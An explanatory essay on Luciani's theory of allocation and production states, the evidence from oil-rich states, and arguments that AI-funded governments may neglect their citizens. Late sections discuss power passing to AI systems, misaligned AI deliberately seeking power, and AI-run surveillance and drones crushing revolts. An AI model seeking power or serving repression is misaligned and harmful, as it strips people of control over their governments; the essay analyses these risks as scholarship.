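# Luciani's allocation and production states, applied to states funded by AI

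## What did Luciani mean by allocation states and production states?

An allocation state gets most of its income from abroad, and its main economic task is to spend that money at home. A production state depends on taxing its own people and businesses, so its revenue rises and falls with the domestic economy. The political economist Giacomo Luciani drew this distinction in 1987 to explain how oil exports had affected Arab governments. Since 2025, writers on AI have taken up related ideas. In the essay series "The Intelligence Curse", Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that powerful actors who can rely on AI instead of people lose their incentive to invest in people. A government that could fund itself from AI would be one such actor.

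Luciani's chapter, "Allocation vs. Production States: A Theoretical Framework", appeared in *The Rentier State* (1987), which he edited with the Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi for the Istituto Affari Internazionali, a research institute in Rome. The book's title came from an older debate about governments that rely on rent.

### Rent from abroad

In economics, rent is the income from owning or controlling something scarce, in excess of what it costs to bring that thing into use. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to produce, including a normal profit, and sells for $70, the remaining $60 is rent. External rent is rent that foreigners pay. Oil is the usual source, but Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, also lists pipeline fees, Suez Canal tolls and, with some hesitation, foreign aid.

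Early twentieth-century economists used "rentier state" for European countries that lent money to governments elsewhere. Ross credits the present meaning to Hossein Mahdavy, who in a 1970 study of Iran applied the term to states that receive substantial rents from foreign individuals, companies or governments. Mahdavy had noticed that the Middle Eastern oil industry of the 1950s used very few local inputs, so few that the revenue amounted to a free gift, as Neves summarises the point in *Timor-Leste*. Neves describes a similar separation between the petroleum industry and the local economy in Timor-Leste, where petroleum supplied 96 per cent of state revenue in 2012. The processing took place in Darwin, Australia, and the Timorese government simply received its profits and taxes.

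Mahdavy's term refers to a kind of income. Luciani was more interested in what a government does with such income, and he sorted states by where their revenue comes from. He called a state "exoteric" if it lives on income from outside its borders and "esoteric" if the income comes from inside them. The words come from the Greek for outer and inner and have nothing to do with secrecy here. An exoteric state becomes an allocation state, while an esoteric state has to be a production state.

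Scholars usually report that Luciani defined an allocation state as one that gets more than 40 per cent of its revenue from oil or other foreign sources and whose spending makes up a substantial share of GDP. The spending condition excludes a small government that lives on foreign fees and spends a twentieth of the national income. Such a government would not need its taxpayers, but most of its citizens would also earn their living without it. Timor-Leste comfortably meets both conditions. Neves puts public spending there at 89 to 107 per cent of non-oil GDP from 2011 to 2013.

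Luciani's 40 per cent threshold is a convention. Cardin (1993), in *Rentierism and the Rentier State*, sets the threshold for a rentier state at 50 per cent and admits that the choice is arbitrary. Ross objects to such cut-offs in statistical work because they imply that oil has little or no influence on a government until its oil income reaches a certain level. The same objection applies to Luciani's threshold. It hardly matters for the big Gulf exporters, which were far above any of these thresholds in the 1980s, but it would matter a good deal for a state that drew a third of its revenue from abroad and the rest from taxes.

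### From foreign income to political quiet

Luciani's argument begins with how a state gets its revenue. A production state must collect revenue from its own population, which requires rules, tax officials and at least a grudging agreement about how much people should pay. An oil exporter can skip most of this. A 1986 account of Libya from MERIP, a publisher of research on the Middle East, explains that such a government needs a few professionals to negotiate with the oil companies, which then in effect collect the revenue for it.

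Growth at home therefore does not make an allocation state richer. Suppose two countries each produce $100 billion a year, excluding oil. One government takes 30 per cent of that in tax. The other levies no tax and receives $30 billion from oil exports. If both domestic economies grow by 10 per cent, the first government gains $3 billion and the second gains nothing. If the oil price halves, the second loses $15 billion, however well its domestic economy is doing. In a passage from the 1990 reprint, quoted in Gray's *Towards a Theory of 'Late Rentierism' in the Arab States*, Luciani writes that without domestic taxation a stronger economy "is not reflected in the income of the state". All other states, he writes, "ride their domestic economies".

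Luciani's best-known conclusion from this is that an allocation state needs no real economic policy: "all it needs is an expenditure policy". A production state loses tax revenue if it ruins its farms or drives out its manufacturers, but an allocation state does not. Gray adds that waste and corruption do an allocation state little harm as long as people receive what they have come to expect. MERIP's account of Libya supports Luciani's conclusion, since the country's development plans after 1975 looked more like schedules for paying out money than economic policies.

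Luciani's claim is about need, though, and governments also do things they have no fiscal need to do. Libya put large sums into farming and heavy industry, and Saudi Arabia subsidised schemes to diversify its economy in the 1970s and 1980s. These efforts do not refute his claim, but they make it harder to test, because it is consistent with both a state that pursues development and one that ignores it.

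Citizens who pay no tax also have a weaker claim to a say in government. Ross attributes this argument to Luciani's chapter and traces it to studies of early modern England and France, where, many historians argue, people began to demand representation when their rulers tried to raise taxes. A ruler who hands out money doesn't have to bargain with his subjects as a king who needs their money does. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, describes an oil state's budget as a promise to spend with almost no tax attached, and argues that people under such a budget demand much less political participation.

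The political scientist John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, disputes the link. He finds little evidence that taxation in the Middle East ever led people to demand an account of how governments used the money. In his account, predatory taxes provoked revolts, especially in the countryside, but no pressure for democracy. If Waterbury is right, the region never had a bargain for oil to end, and more of the argument has to rest on spending, since jobs and benefits can reduce opposition whether or not taxes would have provoked it.

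In a production state, people who think their share is too small have reason to join others in the same position and press for a different tax law or government. In an allocation state, Luciani argued, a person does better by manoeuvring for a larger share within the existing system.

Beblawi describes many examples of such manoeuvring in the Gulf. The law obliged foreign companies to sell through local agents, and merchant families grew rich as agents for particular makes of car. A citizen could act as a *kafil*, or sponsor, lending his name to a foreigner who wanted to practise a trade in return for part of the proceeds. When the Kuwaiti government reserved shares in new companies for every citizen, people who did not want theirs sold the right to buy them. All these people had raised their incomes without any change of institutions, and most of them stood to lose if the institutions changed.

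### Beblawi's four conditions

In his chapter in the volume, Beblawi defines a rentier state by four conditions and explicitly connects the definition to Luciani's distinction. Rent must predominate in the economy, which he concedes is a matter of judgement because every economy contains some rent. The rent must come from abroad. Only a few people may take part in generating it, while the majority distribute or use it. The government must be its main recipient.

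The Arab oil states of the time met these conditions by a wide margin. Oil brought in more than 90 per cent of their budget revenue and at least 95 per cent of their export earnings. It added 60 to 80 per cent to GDP as conventionally measured, but employed no more than 2 to 3 per cent of the labour force.

In a rentier state, only a few people generate the rent. A country that lives on foreign tourists therefore does not qualify if most of its people work to serve them, even though the sunshine is a gift of nature. Ross points out that crop exporters also fall outside the definition, because farming employs many people, generally yields no rent, and brings income to private growers before the treasury. Money that migrant workers send home comes from abroad but goes to families rather than the government. Oil is different because the income reaches the government without first passing through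 the hands of many citizens.

Beblawi calls the foreign origin of the rent crucial. Internal rent, such as a tenant's payment to a landlord, only moves income from one resident to another. A country can have a powerful class of rentiers living on internal rent, but it also needs a vigorous productive sector to pay them. A government that lived on internal rent would therefore still depend on its domestic economy, much as one that lives on taxes does. External rent comes from production in another country, and if the payments are large enough, they can support a population that produces very little. Anyone applying the theory to income from AI has to specify whether that income is internal or external rent.

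### Distribution without a voice

Luciani's theory predicts that an allocation state will hand out money to its citizens and withhold political voice, but not that they will be poor. Ross notes that writers on the rentier state often treat two claims as one, that oil makes governments less democratic and that it makes them worse at promoting development. The second claim is part of the "resource curse", the disputed finding that countries rich in natural resources tend to have worse growth, government or living standards. Luciani's chapter bears on that claim only indirectly, because in his account an allocation state has one less reason to care about growth.

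Beblawi describes Gulf governments as generous. They provided schooling, health care and other services free or nearly free, at a standard he calls usually adequate and sometimes excellent, and most citizens who wanted a government job got one. In Kuwait in the early 1950s, the ruler, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, had the state buy land from notable families at prices that had little to do with market value, to give them an interest in the new state.

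Libya is a starker case, because its government combined large payments with open repression. By MERIP's figures, income per head rose from $1,830 in 1970 to about $8,000 in 1980, and the number of university students grew from 3,000 in 1969 to 20,000 less than a decade later. The government also banned political parties. According to MERIP, the political order rested on intimidating possible opponents and "buying off" everybody else.

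The theory doesn't specify how much an allocation state must hand out, or to whom. Luciani wrote that such a state will "inevitably" end up allocating its income, but he also wrote, in a sentence Neves quotes, that it can do so in a variety of ways. Gray reads the early theory as requiring only a minimum. Once the government has distributed enough to keep the population quiet, it can spend the rest as it likes, including on police and soldiers to deal with anyone who refuses the bargain. So the citizens of an allocation state receive money because their acquiescence is worth buying, and their work has little to do with it. Drago and Laine, who expect states funded by AI to neglect their citizens, make a stronger prediction than Luciani did, and they need to explain why acquiescence, like labor, would no longer be worth paying for.

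### Luciani's later qualifications

Luciani did not think the pattern was permanent. The 1987 volume already treated dependence on foreign rent as a problem to overcome. IAI describes its subject as the challenge of developing productive activity so that these states could raise revenue at home, which might well change their domestic politics. In a 1994 chapter, which Gray cites, Luciani argued that a fiscal crisis can lead to democracy. His earlier argument suggests that this is because a government whose rent collapses must either cut the benefits that kept people quiet or start to tax them, and both give people a new reason to ask for a say in government.

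Jordan in the 1980s fits this reasoning. Ross cites a study by Laurie Brand, who found that a fall in foreign aid and remittances led to greater pressure for political representation there. A shortage of money need not have this effect, as Libya showed in the same decade. MERIP expected Libya's income in 1986 to be about a quarter of what it was in 1981. The government responded by cancelling projects and cutting imports, while Muammar Qaddafi kept 3,000 to 5,000 young militants under his personal control as a counterweight to the army.

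Luciani has more recently narrowed his claim further. In an email reported in Resonans' *How Democracy Slips on Oil*, he calls the rentier model only one part of a broader picture and gives equal weight to a country's history, region and institutions. In 1993, after comparing Saudi Arabia with Iran and Venezuela, Cardin similarly argued that whether rulers can use rent to buy political control depends on how a society distributed power before the rent arrived. Venezuela drew enough of its revenue from oil to pass Cardin's 50 per cent mark, but it still held competitive national elections every five years.

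## Does the record of oil states support the theory?

Venezuela shows that a state funded by oil can hold competitive elections, but one country cannot show whether oil makes democracy less likely. Political scientists have tested that claim on large samples of countries. They have also tested whether people who pay tax demand more of their government, and whether rulers with oil money neglect their people. Luciani's theory depends on the claims about democracy and taxation, but it doesn't predict neglect.

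### Oil and democracy

Before 2001, most of the evidence came from case studies of the Middle East, where nearly every government was authoritarian, with or without oil. Ross compared 113 states worldwide between 1971 and 1997. He scored each one from 0 for a complete autocracy to 10 for a full democracy, and used a regression to test whether its fuel exports, as a share of GDP, predicted its score five years later. He controlled for income per head, exports of other minerals, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mainly rich countries) and the state's score at the start of the five years.

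Each percentage point of GDP in fuel exports went with a score about 0.035 points lower. For a state like Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports were about 45 per cent of GDP in 1995, the difference is roughly 1.5 points. In the model, new oil lowers the score more in poor countries. If a country of 20 million people found a field worth $10 billion a year, its score would fall by 0.93 points if income were $800 a head, but by 0.16 points if it were $8,000. Other minerals had a similar effect to oil, while exports of food and other farm products did not, as Beblawi's definition would suggest. When Ross controlled for whatever else the seven states of the Arabian Peninsula have in common, his estimate for oil shrank by about 60 per cent but remained statistically significant.

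Ross proposed three mechanisms. In the "rentier effect", the state keeps taxes low and spends generously, as Luciani and Beblawi described, and Ross added that a rich state also crowds out independent social groups. In the "repression effect", oil pays for soldiers and police. In the "modernization effect", oil-based growth does not move people into the industrial and service jobs that would give them skills and bargaining power.

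Ross tested the mechanisms by adding a measure of each to the regression and checking whether the estimate for oil shrank. It fell by 17 per cent when he added the share of government revenue that came from taxes on income, profits and sales, by 7 per cent when he added government consumption, and by 6 per cent when he added military spending. Higher employment in industry was associated with more democracy, but he found only weak evidence that oil reduced such employment. The tax result supports Luciani's mechanism, though it leaves most of the association unexplained, and the influence of taxes faded within two or three years. Ross called these tests suggestive because the data were incomplete.

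In a footnote to his article, he reports a bigger problem. Oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he gave each country its own baseline. This method, called country fixed effects, removes lasting differences between countries, so the estimate depends on how each country changes over time. These differences matter because Saudi Arabia and Sweden, for example, differ in many ways besides oil, and something in a country's history might explain both its reliance on oil and its form of government.

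Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged the idea of a resource curse by following countries through time, using data going back to 1800. Among 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they found a pattern consistent with a curse in eight, the opposite pattern in 19 and no clear pattern in 26. In their main regression, which covered 163 countries and used fixed effects, oil income was positively associated with democracy.

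Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and raised two objections. One was that governments had little oil money for most of the two centuries covered. No country produced as much as $100 of oil per head, in constant dollars, before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies kept most of the rent until a wave of nationalisations in the 1970s. According to an estimate they cite, expropriation raised governments' share of oil profits from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. When Andersen and Ross let the effect of oil differ before and after about 1980, and kept the fixed effects, they found no strong evidence of a curse in the earlier period but clear evidence of one in the later period.

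They also objected that Haber and Menaldo compared each oil state with its own past, without a control group. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but states without oil moved much further. After 1980, countries below the $100 threshold became democracies at more than twice the rate of countries above it. With a threshold of $500, the rate was five times as high. So oil seems to have helped authoritarian governments survive a period in which many others fell, though it did not, on average, make oil states more authoritarian than they had been.

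The timing fits Luciani's theory, which applies only once the government itself receives the rent. However, Andersen and Ross concede that they cannot prove nationalisation caused the change, because they lack reliable data on when each government took control. The size of the effect also depends on which year they choose for the break. In one of their models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per head lowers a country's democracy score over five years by one point out of 100 if the break is set at 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is set at 1984. They estimate that oil explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in democracy scores within the oil producers after 1984.

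Part of the remaining disagreement is about what to measure. Ross's 2001 article used oil exports as a share of GDP, which can make a poor country look rich in oil simply because it produces little else. Andersen and Ross prefer the value of oil and gas produced per head. Luciani's definition instead concerns the share of government revenue that comes from abroad. Haber and Menaldo's nearest equivalent covers only 18 countries. Andersen and Ross found a similar break around 1980 in that group, but so small a sample is weak evidence for judging the version of the theory closest to Luciani's. Brooks and Kurtz argue in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development* that such differences in concepts and measures have left the field perhaps further from consensus than it was a decade earlier.

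Missing data may explain some of the conflict. Ross could use only 2,183 of 3,752 possible observations, because studies usually drop a country for any year in which a figure is missing. If secretive oil exporters publish fewer figures, this removes some of the most relevant cases. In *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate*, Lall filled the gaps by multiple imputation, which estimates each missing value several times from the available data and carries the uncertainty into the result. With the gaps filled, the results of several influential studies converged on a curse that has existed only since the nationalisations of the 1970s.

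In countries where oil output peaked between 1960 and 2019 and then fell for at least a decade, governments tended to become more democratic once the decline began. This fits Luciani's later argument that a fiscal crisis can open the way to democracy. Guyana, which began producing oil at the end of 2019, fits the theory less well so far. Swenson and Schmoll conclude in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil has not transformed Guyana's politics in the way the resource curse theory predicts. A few years may be too short to tell, since Andersen and Ross found that the effect of oil was almost five times as large over five years as over one.

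### Taxes and the demand for a say

Comparisons between countries cannot easily separate the effect of taxation from everything else that distinguishes an oil state, but field experiments can isolate that effect because the researcher decides at random who experiences a tax.

The political scientist Laura Paler ran an experiment in a district of Java, Indonesia, reported in *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013). She randomly varied whether 1,863 residents thought of local government revenue as their own taxes or as a windfall. People in the tax group were more willing to monitor the budget and to take political action against the incumbent. But when people also received information about how the government spent its money, the windfall group cared about misuse as much as the tax group. People in oil states may therefore be politically quiet partly because they don't know how their government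 spends its money. Andersen and Ross note that many rulers used their national oil companies to keep transactions secret.

Jonathan Weigel studied a real tax in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020). In Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the provincial government ran a property tax campaign in neighbourhoods chosen at random from a total of 356. It was most residents' first experience of formal taxation. In neighbourhoods with the campaign, 11.6 per cent of owners paid the tax, compared with 0.1 per cent in those without it. The campaign raised political participation by about five percentage points, or 31 per cent, as more people attended public meetings with officials or submitted evaluations of the government.

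This is good evidence that a tax can prompt people to make demands, even in a very weak state where few of them pay it. It is weaker evidence about whether taxes change regimes, because the people of Kananga used channels the government had opened to them, and neither experiment shows that a ruler would give up power in response.

The historical case for that further step usually rests on England, where kings supposedly conceded a parliament because they needed money for war. Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, argues instead that the English crown was already strong enough to tax its nobles heavily before Parliament existed. Attendance began as a duty, and failure to appear at the king's court had marked someone as a rebel since the eleventh century. Towns and counties had to send and pay for representatives with full power to bind them. A knight's attendance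 could cost his community twice the daily wage for military service.

In her account, Parliament lasted because the crown taxed the most powerful people in the country, which gave them a reason to organise and limit the crown's power. On most of the Continent, where rulers lacked that power over the nobility, assemblies declined. The American Revolution does not support the bargaining explanation either, since Britain's demand for taxes and the colonists' demand for representation led to war rather than a bargain.

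Boucoyannis expects taxation to lead to demands on government where a state already taxes effectively, which is compatible with what Weigel found. She objects to the idea that a government's need for money is enough to produce representation. The theory of the allocation state can still hold if she is right, but it has to take more account of which groups stop funding the government. Ross cites research by Jill Crystal, who found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants, the group previously able to bargain with them.

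### Generosity and neglect

Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource rents between 1995 and 2014, just over $8,000 per person a year. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each for decades. Sultan Qaboos quickly expanded public services in Oman, and child mortality there fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, a small circle around President Teodoro Obiang kept the oil money, and most people remained in extreme poverty. Infant mortality there was 263 per 1,000 in 1971 and still 109 in 2010, above the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

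The comparison between Oman and Equatorial Guinea comes from Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's *From Rents to Welfare* (2023), and Drago and Laine also use it. It is slightly uneven, because Oman has exported oil since the 1960s and Equatorial Guinea became a major producer only in the mid-1990s. But fifteen years of large rents should have been enough to reduce Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality much further than they did.

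Eibl and Hertog assume that rulers want to stay in power and keep as much of the rent as they can. Spending on welfare brings them little economic return, and an educated population may become a political danger. Other things being equal, then, Eibl and Hertog expect an oil-rich autocrat to enrich a narrow group and neglect everyone else. A serious threat to the regime gives the autocrat a reason to spend on welfare, since it can win over people who might otherwise support the rebels. Oman faced such a threat in the 1960s and 1970s, when a Marxist-led movement fought the government in the southern region of Dhofar.

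They developed this argument from the history of Oman and then tested it on countries worldwide. For countries that had faced subversive movements, they used a synthetic control method, which combines data from other countries to estimate how welfare would have developed without the threat. They also compared changes in welfare between threatened and unthreatened countries. Welfare improved in response to movements that sought to take over the central government, but only in oil-rich states. This explains how the same kind of revenue can produce both the generosity that Beblawi saw and the neglect that other theorists predict. It also means that citizens who pay nothing into the treasury can still get a share of the money if their rulers have reason to fear them.

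Saudi Arabia shows a similar pattern within one country. Okruhlik (1999), in *Rentier Wealth, Unruly Law, and the Rise of Opposition*, describes how the government long neglected the Eastern Province, where members of the Shia minority worked in the oil industry but had few schools and hospitals. Development money arrived after riots in 1979 and 1980. She also shows that spending can create opponents. During the budget cuts of the mid-1980s, the government continued to fund Islamic universities, hoping to strengthen its legitimacy, but these became centres of early opposition to the royal family.

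The amount of rent per person matters as well. Cammett, Diwan and Leber (2019), in *Is Oil Wealth Good or Bad for Private Sector Development?*, argue that rulers share rent in proportion to the threat each group poses. In the small Gulf states, large payments leave citizens with much to lose from a revolt, so rulers can safely let private business grow. Algeria and Iraq have far less oil income per person, and their rulers have a reason to hold back a rich and independent business class because it might finance a rebellion. Cammett and colleagues support this with descriptive comparisons and a formal model, but acknowledge that they fitted the model's assumptions to produce the result.

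### Institutions before oil and pressure after it

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. Its sovereign wealth fund, which invests the oil income, holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden attributes the country's success largely to the institutions it had before the oil. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable civil service, little corruption, working courts and a press that watched the government. But Norway is a weaker counterexample to Luciani's theory than it seems, because oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue, below his 40 per cent threshold, and the government still taxes its citizens for much of the rest.

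Studies of many countries also find that oil does little harm to existing democracies. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, in *The Heterogeneous Effect of Oil Discoveries on Democracy* (2019), found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic did not. Caselli and Tesei, in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (2011), found that windfalls had no effect on the political system in democracies. The likely political effect of an oil discovery therefore depends on what kind of government receives the money.

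Autocrats with plenty of oil cannot ignore their people either. Gray argues that since about 1990 the Gulf monarchies have been in a stage he calls "late rentierism", in which rulers still refuse to let elections change the leadership but have to respond to society's needs, including jobs. Saudi Arabia's population roughly doubled between 1980 and about 2010, and its oil income per person never returned to the level of the 1970s. Official unemployment was around 11 per cent, but Gray cites estimates of 15 to 20 per cent or more. Young Saudis without work worried the government, which also faced violent Islamist opposition, even though their unemployment did not add to its revenue problem in Luciani's sense.

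"Responsive" is a loose term, since Gray doesn't say how much a ruler must concede before it applies. His examples still count against the early claim that an allocation state needs only an expenditure policy. Dubai, Abu Dhabi and Qatar used oil and gas money to build other industries, and several Gulf states introduced weak legislatures or tolerated more open media. Gray cites Sean Foley's observation that greater political pluralism in the 2000s coincided with an oil boom, which is when, according to the early theory, rulers should have conceded least.

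## How does the "intelligence curse" apply the idea to AI?

Gulf rulers with plenty of oil money don't need young people's taxes, but they still worry about youth unemployment. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that "labor-replacing AI" would free rulers from that worry too. Such AI, which nobody has built yet, could do nearly everything that people now do for wages, and do it better, faster or more cheaply.

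The argument covers companies and bureaucracies as well as states. For a state, it has five steps:

1. States invest in ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in revenue, and they can remove a government by voting or rebelling.
2. AI and robots will take over almost all paid work.
3. The state will then get its revenue from companies that make or use AI, so educating its citizens will no longer make it richer.
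4. AI will also do the work of soldiers, police and officials, which will make the state much harder to overthrow.
5. The state will therefore lose its incentive to invest in its people.

Drago and Laine write mostly about revenue, but their argument depends just as much on the fourth step. If people can still remove a government, it has a reason to look after them whether or not they pay tax.

The conclusion is about incentives, which governments do not always follow. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine concede that culture and institutions can counteract these incentives for a long time, but they expect the incentives to prevail eventually because states compete. They take this point from MacInnes and colleagues' *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), which includes an example from the ancient world. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite of charioteers dominated the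 battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and once states could use it, power spread more widely and inequality fell.

If AI replaced labor, a government that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone a basic income might fall behind a rival that let its companies reinvest the money. Luciani's theory doesn't include this competitive pressure, because an oil exporter can pay its citizens without pumping less oil.

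### Why the effect might be stronger than oil's

Oil states have a long-term reason to develop the rest of their economies, because their oil or the demand for it will eventually run out. *The Intelligence Curse* gives the example of Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030, a plan to support other kinds of business, and notes that the government has tried to reform its treatment of women at the same time. AI does not run out, and it keeps improving, so a state funded by AI would have less reason to diversify. This argument is only partly convincing, because a country can lose its income from AI without the technology running out, for example if a foreign company builds a better or cheaper model.

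The other reason is that oil replaces only taxpayers. An oil state still needs people to manage the industry, run the ministries and serve in the army, and all of them can refuse to cooperate. Drago and Laine expect AI and robots to replace these people as well. If that happened, the state would depend less on its population than any oil state ever has, so the history of oil states cannot show how it would behave.

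### Where the prediction of neglect comes from

Luciani's name appears in the essays only once, in a passage that *The Intelligence Curse* quotes from Eibl and Hertog. The passage contrasts two predictions about rulers with oil money. Rentier state theory, for which Eibl and Hertog cite Beblawi and Luciani's 1987 volume, predicts that such rulers will pacify their people with generous welfare. Formal models by Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2004) and by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2009) predict that rulers will provide very little welfare, because a small elite takes the rent and can get rich without a domestic economy.

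Drago and Laine adopt the second prediction. They agree with Luciani that a state with enough outside income has no fiscal reason to develop its economy. But Luciani expected the state to spend much of that income on its citizens, while Drago and Laine expect it to withhold the money. Although they use the term "rentier state", their main prediction comes from models of kleptocratic rule that compete with Luciani's theory.

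Some of their supporting material is weak. They ask how the Democratic Republic of the Congo can have $24 trillion in untapped minerals while an estimated 73.5 per cent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But unmined minerals earn a government nothing, and the World Bank passage they quote attributes the country's condition to conflict, instability and authoritarian rule.

They also cite a more relevant source, Miguel Centeno's 1997 study of war and taxation in Latin America. Income from selling guano, bird droppings used as fertiliser, allowed Peru's government to abolish an unpopular tax in 1855 and put off building a modern tax system. This supports Luciani's point that a state with outside income has less need to tax, but it doesn't show that such a state will leave its people poor.

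*Position* (2026), a later paper in favour of taxing AI, overstates the case. It lists Saudi Arabia and Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which contradicts Eibl and Hertog's account of Oman. The paper also urges governments to pass an AI tax before they lose the incentive to care for their citizens. But it attributes that loss to governments getting most of their revenue from taxes on AI, so its remedy could contribute to the problem.

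### A related argument about taxes

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), published three months before the essays, makes a similar argument and cites Beblawi and Luciani's volume. It argues that economies and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can function without human work. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has to care whether they are skilled and inventive. If AI systems did most of the work and made most of the discoveries, they would also generate most of the tax revenue. The government would then gain more from supporting AI than from educating people, and one of the main pressures for democracy would weaken.

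Kulveit and colleagues describe rentier states much as Luciani did, and they don't assume that people will be poor. In what they call "relative disempowerment", people might live well on investments or a basic income while losing their influence over the economy and the state. In "absolute disempowerment", they would struggle to meet their basic needs. Relative disempowerment resembles a generous allocation state. Drago and Laine consider something like it the best case, and compare it to a richer but more unequal and static Norway.

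The two works also differ on redistribution. Drago and Laine doubt that it would happen on a large scale. They cite the argument in *The Great Leveler* that large falls in inequality have historically come only from total war, revolution, state collapse or pandemics. Kulveit and colleagues worry more that if it did happen, citizens living on state payments would have lost their economic power over the state and come under its economic power.

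Drago and Laine also disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about who would end up in charge. Drago and Laine expect powerful people to control the AI, at least for a while, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think power might pass to AI systems without anyone planning it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that this could happen only if the AI were misaligned, meaning that it did not do what people wanted, and treats AI that deliberately seeks power as a much greater concern. The intelligence curse does not depend on misaligned AI, since a system that obeyed a ruler with no use for the population would be enough to cause it.

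Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, also argues that AI could give elites a reason to dismantle public education and no reason to support a basic income. But he presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that deserves attention because it would be so bad, while Drago and Laine call it the default.

### Would votes protect people?

People without jobs could still vote. If AI replaced most workers, people without jobs would be a majority and could elect a government that taxed AI companies and shared out the money. A stronger army would not by itself stop them, so the five steps do not rule this out.

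Drago and Laine largely accept this. They write that a stable and effective democracy can override economic incentives, and that democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse. They cite Masi and Ricciuti's study of oil discoveries in support. But they reply that few countries are democratic enough to rely on this, and that freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the nineteenth year in a row.

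Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections might continue but matter less, as politicians come to depend on AI systems to write and interpret laws and AI companies use their growing wealth to influence policy. A government would also lose less by taking rights away from people whose work it didn't need.

This last point assumes that people have kept their rights largely because they were useful. Some evidence supports this, but Boucoyannis's history of the English parliament shows that a government's need for revenue does not by itself produce representation. The record of democratic oil states cannot settle the question either, because those states still needed their citizens as workers, soldiers and officials. Votes seem likely to protect people in established democracies for some time after their work loses its value, but nobody knows for how long.

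### Would rulers still fear a revolt?

Eibl and Hertog found that oil-rich autocrats improved welfare when rebels threatened to take over the central government. Drago and Laine give three reasons why this finding offers little hope. They say that paying people off does not remove the underlying incentive to neglect them, that a ruler can always go back to repression, and that AI would help the state detect threats early and defeat an uprising with autonomous drones.

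The first reason matters little to someone who receives the schools and hospitals. The second is fair, although Oman's public services kept improving for decades after its rebellion ended. Most of the argument therefore depends on the third, which is a prediction about surveillance and weapons. That prediction has nothing to do with where the state gets its money, since a state funded by income tax could use the same drones.

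Kulveit and colleagues explain that a government can't currently mistreat its population too badly, because its soldiers and police come from that population and might overthrow the government or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse an order. Automated security forces that reliably obeyed would remove both limits.

It is less certain that the technology would favour governments. Elsewhere in their essays, Drago and Laine concede that cheap drones might help a rebel leader defeat an existing army, and they are unsure whether AI would make coups easier or harder.

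"The Intelligence Curse" predicts that AI will replace office workers first and manual workers later, as robots improve. Governments might then have many unemployed citizens while still relying on human soldiers and police. If rulers with AI revenue behaved like the oil-rich autocrats that Eibl and Hertog studied, they would be most likely to spend on welfare during this period. It is unclear whether they would keep spending once they had automated the army.

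People might also do well without threatening anyone if AI made food, housing and medicine so cheap that even a slightly generous government might support the whole population. *The Intelligence Curse* accepts that abundance could keep people alive and comfortable, but does not trust an arrangement in which they have no power. Kulveit and colleagues add that necessities might not become cheap, because AI systems would compete with people for land, energy and raw materials.

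### Does the argument need the resource curse?

*The Intelligence Curse* treats the resource curse as an established pattern, but research on oil states is divided. There is stronger evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive than that it generally leads them to neglect their people.

Drago and Laine's essays also offer support from outside the study of oil, using the historian Ian Morris's argument that societies change their values when their technology changes. Almost all farming societies became hierarchical and patriarchal. Industrial states had reasons to want educated workers, prosperous consumers and enough freedom for scientists and entrepreneurs. If Morris is right, people gained rights partly because industry made them more valuable, and they could lose those rights if AI made them less so. The intelligence curse argument can therefore hold even if there is no general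 resource curse. It would then depend on a very broad reading of history, which is harder to test than a claim about oil and gives little idea of how quickly governments would change.

### Will people keep paid work?

Many parents would probably prefer a human teacher even if an AI taught better. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that this preference won't keep teachers employed if the state has no reason to fund schools and parents have no income to pay for them. This explains how job losses elsewhere could spread to teaching, but it assumes that most people have already lost their incomes.

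The economists whom Drago and Laine cite are less certain about that. In Korinek and Suh's main scenario, AI eventually automates every task and wages collapse. In another, AI remains unable to do some tasks, and wages fall sharply but later recover. Matthew Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level by 2045, and a two in three chance by 2125. He expects wages to fall partly because AI doesn't need food, so it could work for less than it costs to keep a person alive.

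A standard reply in economics is that people would still have a comparative advantage. Even if AI were better at everything, it would still make economic sense for people to do the tasks where they were least far behind. Carvalho thinks this argument may fail because it treats human skills as fixed. People who expect to lose to AI may stop learning and fall further behind.

But employment alone would not preserve the state's incentive. If most people had jobs but earned a tiny share of national income, they would still contribute little to the treasury. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) similarly argues that whether full automation leads to mass unemployment depends partly on how little people are willing to work for and on progress in robotics, but that workers would very plausibly become poorer relative to the owners of capital and AI. Drago and Laine acknowledge,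 however, that states would have a reason to invest in education even if only a small fraction of people remained economically valuable, since they would need to find and train them.

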